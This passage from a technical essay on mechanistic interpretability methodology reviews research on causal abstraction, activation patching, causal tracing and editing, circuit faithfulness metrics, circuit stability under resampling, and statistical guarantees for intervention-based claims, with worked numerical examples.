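Researchers could also allow more complex maps but penalize their complexity. Probing research had the same problem, since a powerful enough probe can learn a property by itself. Researchers proposed comparing each probe with one trained on arbitrary labels, plotting accuracy against complexity, or measuring how much information it takes to describe the probe and its errors. Sutter and colleagues note that the debate never settled on a solution. At a minimum, researchers could train the same map on a network with random weights and report both scores. For the most complex map on the indirect-object task, both scores would be about 100 per cent, so the trained model's score would mean very little.

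### Testing on unfamiliar inputs

A map that only stores answers should fail on inputs it has never seen. In the main indirect-object experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the 410-million-parameter model with random weights. On the trained model, complex maps still scored 100 per cent and rotations scored fairly high. Testing with new names therefore distinguished a model that can perform the task from one that can't, without restricting the map.

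But new inputs of the same kind may not be enough. In the matching task, the objects were random numbers, so practically every test object was new, yet the maps still scored over 80 per cent on random networks. They had apparently learned a general way of comparing objects. The experiment with two known algorithms also used new random objects for testing, and complex maps still failed to identify the right algorithm. Changing the names worked because the change went beyond the variation in the training data. Setting some examples aside doesn't guarantee that a test will go beyond that variation.

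### What it means to implement an algorithm

Philosophers had a similar debate about computers long before interpretability research began. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object runs almost any program, because we can match the object's successive states to the program's. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also affect one another the way the program's parts do. The theorem by Sutter and colleagues shows that adding causal requirements doesn't solve the problem if we can divide the object into parts however we like.

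Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this conclusion. They say that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under some permitted class of maps, and they are willing to permit all maps because the map lets a researcher control the network. For every "what if" question about the algorithm, the map specifies which change to make to the network, and the network then produces the predicted result.

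This control is less impressive than it sounds, because in the adding example we got the network to output 14 by looking up the right answer and choosing an activation that produces it. We could have controlled the network just as well by writing 14 directly into its output. Geiger and colleagues themselves don't think every implementation explains much. They think a good explanation should also predict what a system will do in untested situations, including after further training.

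Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures, one of shapes and one of faces, are alike in the way described above. If the child solves the task by checking each pair and comparing the results, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we would expect the child to manage a new version with arrows instead of faces. If the child fails, the original explanation was too general. The same reasoning applies to a language model that decides whether a price falls between two limits. If it compares numbers in a general way, it should not matter whether the price is in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and co-workers (2025) in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task.

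They also suggest that the theorem has limited practical importance, because Sutter and colleagues had difficulty learning the required maps and even reversible networks failed. That is true only of the algorithm that stores the first object. Reversible networks reached near-perfect scores for most of the other combinations. The argument from generalisation is stronger because it doesn't depend on complex maps being hard to find. It implies that a high interchange intervention accuracy is only initial evidence, and that how well the same map works under new conditions matters more.

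### Several algorithms for one network

Even with simple maps, one network can match several algorithms. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Méloux and co-workers that demonstrated this and also showed that one algorithm can match different parts of a network.

The first kind is easy to produce. Suppose the adding network has three hidden neurons that simply copy the three numbers, and an output neuron that adds them all at once. We can divide the hidden neurons into groups in five ways and treat each group's sum as one variable:

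| Groups | Algorithm |
|---|---|
| First, second, third | Add three separate numbers |
| First and second, third | Add the first two, then the third |
| First and third, second | Add the first and third, then the second |
| Second and third, first | Add the last two, then the first |
| All three together | Compute the total in one step |

All five algorithms have an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent. For instance, copying the values of the first two neurons from [4, 5, 6] into [1, 3, 5] gives 4 + 5 + 5 = 14, as the second algorithm predicts, and copying the last two gives 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, as the fourth predicts. With ten numbers, there would be 115,975 ways to group them, all with perfect scores. Restricting each partial sum to one direction in activation space doesn't rule any of them out, because every partial sum has such a direction.

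Three of the algorithms differ in which two numbers they add first, and all three are wrong about the network, because it doesn't add any two of them first. More swaps of these whole groups won't reveal this, but swapping only the first neuron will. That swap gives 4 + 3 + 5 = 12, so the first number is still separate from the second. An algorithm whose only variables are "first + second" and "third" has no variable that corresponds to this change.

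Evidence from other layers would also help. If a network adds the first two numbers before the third, it should have a later layer in which we can swap their sum but not either number alone. Failing to find the separate numbers there would support this order, provided we search with a limited class of maps. With unrestricted maps, we would find every variable in every layer, as long as the network loses no information about its input.

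The second kind of ambiguity arises when a network stores the same information in several places. If two successive layers both hold the partial sum, a swap in either layer gives the predicted total. The test correctly shows that each layer holds the variable at that stage, but it gives no reason to call either one *the* location.

Sometimes the choice between algorithms depends on what the explanation is for. Suppose a network adds correctly except that it always gives 7 for [2, 2, 2]. Ordinary addition would match it slightly less than perfectly, while addition with a special rule for [2, 2, 2] could match it perfectly. Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar case and point out that the simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation, because it lets us describe the exception as a mistake and may predict more about new inputs. But someone who needs to know exactly when this network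 fails would choose the special rule.

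## When a measured effect supports an explanation

Patching gives the exact effect of one change on one prompt, but researchers use such effects to support claims that vary widely in strength. Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher replaces the output of one attention head with that head's output on "The Colosseum is in", and the model answers "Rome" instead. The table lists four claims the researcher might make about the head and the evidence each requires.

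| Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Changing the head changed the answer | An ordinary run and a patched run on each prompt that the claim covers |
| The model needs the head to answer "Paris" | Runs without the head's contribution, with a stated replacement for it |
| The head is the mechanism that recalls the city | Tests of what the head reads and how later parts use its output, plus tests that rule out rival explanations |
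| The account will hold on new inputs | Tests on inputs that differ from the original ones, or a good reason to think the differences don't matter |

### From a changed answer to a mechanism

The first claim can be true when the second is false. Let Y be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose the head contributes +3 to Y on the Eiffel Tower prompt and −3 on the Colosseum prompt, while the rest of the network contributes +1 and −1 respectively.

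| Run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" | Head | Rest of the network | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | +3 | +1 | +4 | Paris |
| Head set to its Colosseum value | −3 | +1 | −2 | Rome |
| Head set to its average over both prompts | 0 | +1 | +1 | Paris |

Patching in the head's Colosseum value changes the answer, but the model still answers "Paris" when the average replaces the head's contribution. The Colosseum value adds support for "Rome", while the average only removes support for "Paris".

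Joshi and colleagues discuss this step in a case study on why sufficient does not mean necessary. Patching a set of components S shows that

average of p(y | x, do(S = s)) ≠ average of p(y | x),

where s is the substituted value and the averages cover the tested prompts. So changing S is sufficient to shift the output on average. Necessity is a claim about a particular prompt, namely that the output would have been different with S set to zero. The two statements differ both in the replacement value and in whether they concern an average or a single case.

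Heimersheim and Nanda would call the head in the example necessary, because replacing its value with the one from the alternative prompt breaks the behaviour. Both definitions are reasonable, so anyone who writes that a model "needs" a component should specify what replaced the component.

The third claim requires more evidence. Patching shows that at least one set of components has the effect, but Joshi and colleagues point out that "the mechanism" implies there is only one, apart from differences the researcher has declared unimportant. In the example, the rest of the network also favours "Paris". The head might also just pass on a city that an earlier MLP retrieved, and the patched run would look the same.

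Either the third or the fourth claim can be true without the other. The head might have the same effect for every landmark even if the researcher is wrong about how it works. Or the researcher might be right about how it works for the Eiffel Tower, but the model might use a different head for the Louvre.

Joshi and colleagues used the language model Claude Opus 4.5 to check whether 186 claims from 50 papers went beyond what their methods support. The model assigned one of Pearl's three levels to each claim's method and one to its wording. For 53.5 per cent of the claims, the wording was at a higher level than the method. The figure falls to 47 per cent without the claims that the model flagged only for conventional wording, such as "the circuit".

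Seven language models then repeated the classification, with only moderate agreement. The scheme also puts all activation patching at the level of intervention and words like "encodes" at the level of counterfactuals. Patching one prompt arguably does answer a counterfactual question, so many of the mismatches depend on a disputed classification. But calling something "the circuit", if meant literally, requires evidence that patching alone doesn't provide.

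### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues had used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit when changing a fact. This seems sensible, since one would expect to change a fact most easily where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the idea one fact at a time:

1. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly.
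2. For each fact and layer, they measured the tracing effect, which is the share of the probability lost to noise that returned when they restored five neighbouring MLP layers.
3. They edited the fact at a single layer with ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, to make the model give a chosen false answer.
4. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved. An increase from 0.01 to 0.98, for example, scores 0.97/0.99, or 98 per cent.

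If tracing showed where to edit, edits should have worked better at layers with larger tracing effects. The correlation between tracing effect and edit score was −0.13 at layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these tests, the layer alone explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The strongest relationship came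 from a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to restore the right answer to a prompt with a noisy subject.

In Hase and colleagues' view, causal tracing is for finding where a model carries information about a fact, while editing requires finding where a change would best alter what the model expresses. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong. The Eiffel Tower example shows how the two locations can differ. The head supplies most of the support for "Paris", but an edit to any other part that adds −6 to Y would also make the model answer "Rome". Tracing may still have helped in choosing the token position for an edit, because ROME works better on average at the subject's last token, where tracing had found large effects.

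Later work found that location can matter when the goal is to remove a fact permanently. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compares edits to the components that supply a fact with edits to the components that put the recalled fact into the required output format. Edits to the formatting components were less robust, since the fact was still available inside the model and other components could express it in another format. This qualifies the earlier result without contradicting it, because the paper tests whether a change lasts rather than whether the model gives a new answer to one prompt.

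### Successful edits at random locations

Researchers also treat a successful edit as evidence that they have found the right location. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this inference with a published method for making a model more truthful. The method trains a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B to separate truthful from untruthful answers. It then picks the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and adds a direction to the output of each.

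Editing these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while the same kind of edit at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This difference is weaker evidence that the heads were special than it first seemed, because the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the directions. A head with a poor probe may therefore also get a poor direction, and the random heads might have worked just as well with a better edit.

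Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. At the heads chosen using the probes, the edit worked about as well as one trained without restriction to particular heads. At random heads, it often worked equally well. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five where editing a single head was just as effective, though none of the five had an accurate probe.

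The experiment covers one behaviour in one model, but it shows that even an extremely successful edit at a single head doesn't establish where a model represents something. Training finds whatever change to a head produces the desired answers, including ones the head would never produce by itself. Patching in a value from a real prompt is a better test because the researcher can't choose the value to get the desired result.

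### The same circuit with different scores

Claims about whole circuits usually rest on faithfulness, which measures how closely a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour when researchers ablate everything outside it. Wang and colleagues reported that the indirect-object circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeated the test with small changes.

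| Change to the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Higher |
| Replace activity with values from other prompts instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate at all token positions, not just those named in the circuit | Lower |
| Calculate the replacement averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average the percentages | Higher |

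The score could exceed 100 per cent or fall below zero, depending on the combination. The version that best matched the proposed circuit ablated connections at specific positions, and its median score was well above 100 per cent.

The last row of the table involves only arithmetic. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.4. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.7/2.05, or 83 per cent. Averaging each prompt's percentage, 75 and 400, gives 237.5 per cent. Neither figure describes both prompts well. Miller and colleagues also found large variation between prompts in the real circuit, so a good average can come from scores far too high on some prompts and far too low on others.

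According to "Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust", the ablation method partly defines the task. If researchers replace activations outside the circuit with their averages over similar sentences, the model keeps the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose the right name. If they use zeros instead, the circuit also has to work out that a name is needed. This explains some of the differences between scores, but not why a circuit should look better when researchers change the order in which they average and calculate percentages.

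The same problem affects benchmarks for methods that search for circuits automatically. Some of these benchmarks use Tracr networks, whose correct circuits researchers know in advance. One such network calculates what fraction of the characters so far are x's, and one of its attention heads uses its input only for the position of each character. Positions are the same in every text of the same length, so replacing the head's input with activity from another such text preserves them, while replacing it with zeros removes them. The connection that carries this input to the head is therefore part of the correct circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

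An earlier benchmark compared circuits found by resampling with an answer key based on zeros, and the search methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used a matching answer key and made all three methods score individual connections, all three recovered the circuits perfectly. Tracr networks are an easy test, though, because their components interact so little.

### How much circuits vary with the data

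Even with a fixed test, a search may find a different circuit when it uses different prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat circuit discovery as a statistical problem. The importance of a connection e is its average effect over a population of prompt pairs:

μ(e) = E[effect of e on the pair (x, x')].

Researchers estimate this average from a sample of pairs, then apply a rule, such as a cut-off, to decide which connections belong to the circuit. Both steps can introduce variation.

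In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was often about half its average effect. For attribution patching estimates, it was often larger than the average. Méloux and colleagues take this to mean that the importance of a single connection is hard to determine precisely. But variation between prompts isn't measurement error, and averages over many prompts vary much less. If the standard deviation is half the average, the standard error with 100 prompts is 5 per cent of the average.

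Small errors can still change which connections pass the cut-off, though. Suppose the cut-off is 0.100 and a connection's true average effect is 0.105. With 100 prompts and a standard error of 5 per cent of that effect, the estimate falls below the cut-off about 17 per cent of the time. If the standard deviation across prompts is as large as the average effect, the standard error is 10 per cent and this happens about 32 per cent of the time. A circuit with many borderline connections will therefore change from sample to sample even when each estimate is fairly accurate.

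To measure this, Méloux and colleagues repeated each circuit search on 100 bootstrap samples, made by drawing prompts at random from the original dataset with repeats allowed. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits with 20 connections each, 14 of them shared, score 14/26, or 0.54. Across three tasks and three models, the average was 0.561 for bootstrap samples, 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. New datasets should contain at least as much sampling noise as bootstrap samples, so the lower bootstrap figure may partly reflect how bootstrap samples are made.

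Many of these circuits also reproduced the model's behavior poorly. In the bootstrap tests, their answers differed from the full model's 44 per cent of the time on average. An ordinary faithfulness check would have rejected many of them, so their instability is weaker evidence about the circuits that careful researchers would report.

In a more troubling comparison, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to complete a range of years with a later year. One choice of settings gave a circuit with 28 connections that disagreed with the model on 19 per cent of inputs, and another gave a circuit with 10 connections that disagreed on 20 per cent. The two circuits shared only three connections, but their performance on the task was so similar that it gave almost no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

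Méloux and colleagues recommend publishing the results of at least 100 bootstrap searches and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8. The index treats all connections alike, so a circuit with a stable core may still score low because its minor connections change. They also note that unstable results don't prove that several circuits explain the behaviour equally well, because some of the instability may come from sampling noise or approximation error. More data can reduce sampling noise, but it won't help to choose between two circuits that fit equally well on every prompt.

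### Guarantees that survive repeated checking

Researchers often look at their results while an experiment is still running, which can make ordinary confidence intervals misleading. A 95 per cent interval misses the true average at most 5 per cent of the time if the number of tests is fixed in advance. Someone who checks after every 100 tests and stops when the result looks good has many chances to be misled, so the actual error rate is higher than 5 per cent.

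*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) solves this with confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives a new range after each test, and there is at least a 95 per cent chance that *all* of the ranges contain the true average. The researcher can therefore check the results at any time and stop whenever the evidence is strong enough.

The simplest version works for any score between 0 and 1. It divides the permitted 5 per cent error among all possible stopping points, with smaller shares for later ones. After 2,000 tests, an ordinary interval of the same type extends 0.030 on either side of the observed average, and allowing for early stopping widens this to 0.070.

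A second version is much more precise when scores vary little. It imagines a gambler who bets against a proposed average m. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money, and each test multiplies it by

1 + λ(score − m),

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the score is known. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Once it does reach 20, we can rule out m with 95 per cent confidence.

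Suppose we want to show that a patch restores more than 90 per cent of a behaviour, and every test scores 0.97. With a bet of 0.5, each test multiplies the money by 1 + 0.5 × (0.97 − 0.90) = 1.035. Starting from 1, the money passes 20 after 88 tests.

The real experiments needed similar numbers of tests. Asiaee restored circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. The 13-head circuit recovered 97.2 per cent of the logit difference on average. The betting method needed 102 tests to confirm a recovery of at least 90 per cent, while the simpler method needed 1,875.

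Restoring the three name movers alone recovered 96.4 per cent, and 110 tests were enough to confirm that the recovery was at least 90 per cent. The heads that detect the repeated name hardly matter when researchers restore the name movers directly, so this guarantee supports the claim that restoring the three heads restores the behaviour, but not that they are the whole mechanism. The score also can't exceed 1, so it doesn't show when a patch makes the behaviour stronger than it was originally.

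The guarantee applies to stated populations of prompts and interventions, which here are sentences like those in the sample and patches that follow one particular rule. It doesn't cover other kinds of sentences or other replacement values. It also doesn't cover every sentence in the population, since the average can be 97 per cent even if the patch fails completely on 3 per cent of prompts.

The result of a test can depend heavily on which interventions it includes. Asiaee simplified a small network that recognises handwritten digits by reducing one layer from 512 units to 256. Asiaee then swapped the values of a random selection of these units between two images in both networks, and checked whether the networks' answers still agreed. The table shows how often they did.

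| Method of simplification | Each unit swapped with probability 0.1 | Each unit swapped with probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merge units | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Keep random units | 95.4% | 52.1% |

All three simplified networks pass a 90 per cent threshold with mild swaps, but all fall far below it with severe ones. More tests would narrow the uncertainty around each figure but couldn't show which swaps matter for the explanation.

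Researchers may also search for failures without changing the population that the guarantee covers. If they test one kind of intervention twice as often as it occurs in the stated population, each of those results counts half as much. In the digit experiments, this made failures easier to find but could delay confirming high fidelity. Researchers who search many components and report the best one need a further correction. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, the simplest correction raises the gambler's target from 20 to 2,880, and the invented patch above would need 232 tests instead of 88.

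Asiaee acknowledges that the method solves only the estimation problem. It can show that a score is reliable, but not that the score is evidence for the proposed mechanism.

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want researchers to say why a score should count as evidence. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the evidence to support one causal claim over its rivals. For a claim that patching has found a circuit, they list three:

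- The chosen components include all the paths that produce the behaviour.
- The patch doesn't activate a path that is normally dormant.
- The output measure captures the behaviour in question.

The review covered ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing, chosen deliberately rather than at random and coded by one person. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, although six discussed some of these assumptions. Five offered a score, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions separately, and another three partly did so.

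In a larger audit of 30 papers, neither of the two coders found a paper with a dedicated section, again, but they read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue. An abstract can't show whether the main text has such a section, so this result adds little. The coders also agreed in only 57 per cent of cases on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions.

Some of the coding in the smaller audit is questionable too. Lin and Liu record the indirect-object paper as having no test that could have counted against its assumptions, but Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete and reported sets of heads for which it clearly wasn't. The audit shows that dedicated sections are uncommon, but it doesn't reliably measure how often researchers examine their assumptions.

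Lin and Liu propose that researchers state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and, if so, what strategy supports it. In the main text, researchers should list the assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false. Lin and Liu borrow this practice from economics, where researchers routinely debate such assumptions because they can't rerun an economy.

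The case for disclosing assumptions is weaker for the first of the four claims, because a rerun measures a patch's effect directly, and much stronger for claims about mechanisms and new inputs. A reader of the indirect-object paper, for instance, would benefit from knowing which conclusions depend on the circuit being complete. As Lin and Liu recognise, a list of assumptions could easily become boilerplate, so the most useful part of the proposal is the requirement to say what result would count against each one.

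### Judging a method by its usefulness

Some researchers would avoid much of this debate by judging interpretability methods on practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues describe the pragmatic position of Nanda and co-workers (2025) as choosing a measurable task on which success would contribute to a larger goal, then seeing which methods do well. Measures of a method's internal quality, such as how accurately a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations, matter little if they don't predict success on such tasks.

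There are good reasons to hold this position. Hase and colleagues used ROME to change the answers they wanted to change, even though causal tracing was a poor guide to where it would work. The edits at random heads made Alpaca more truthful without showing where in the model truthfulness is located. *Mechanistic Unlearning* suggests comparing localisation methods by how well they help remove facts, since the correct explanation of a large model is unknown but researchers can check whether a removed fact comes back.

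Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative about the larger goal only if it rules out explanations that would fit the test but fail later. Their example is probes trained on sparse autoencoder features, which can work well on one dataset and fail on another. In their view, the original data didn't determine which features would keep working, and a theory of identifiability would have made the failure predictable.

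A pragmatist can answer that testing on the new data would have revealed the same problem. This answer is adequate when such data exist. Someone building a filter for known types of harmful prompts can set some of those prompts aside and measure how well the filter performs on them, regardless of why it works. But nobody can test the filter on a jailbreak that hasn't been invented yet, and a correct account of what makes the model refuse would be valuable in that case.

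The guarantees of causal theory also depend on assumptions about the data, so the theory doesn't remove this difficulty. But researchers can use it to identify which conditions to check, such as whether sentiment ever changed while the topic stayed the same, and they can often check them before using the method.
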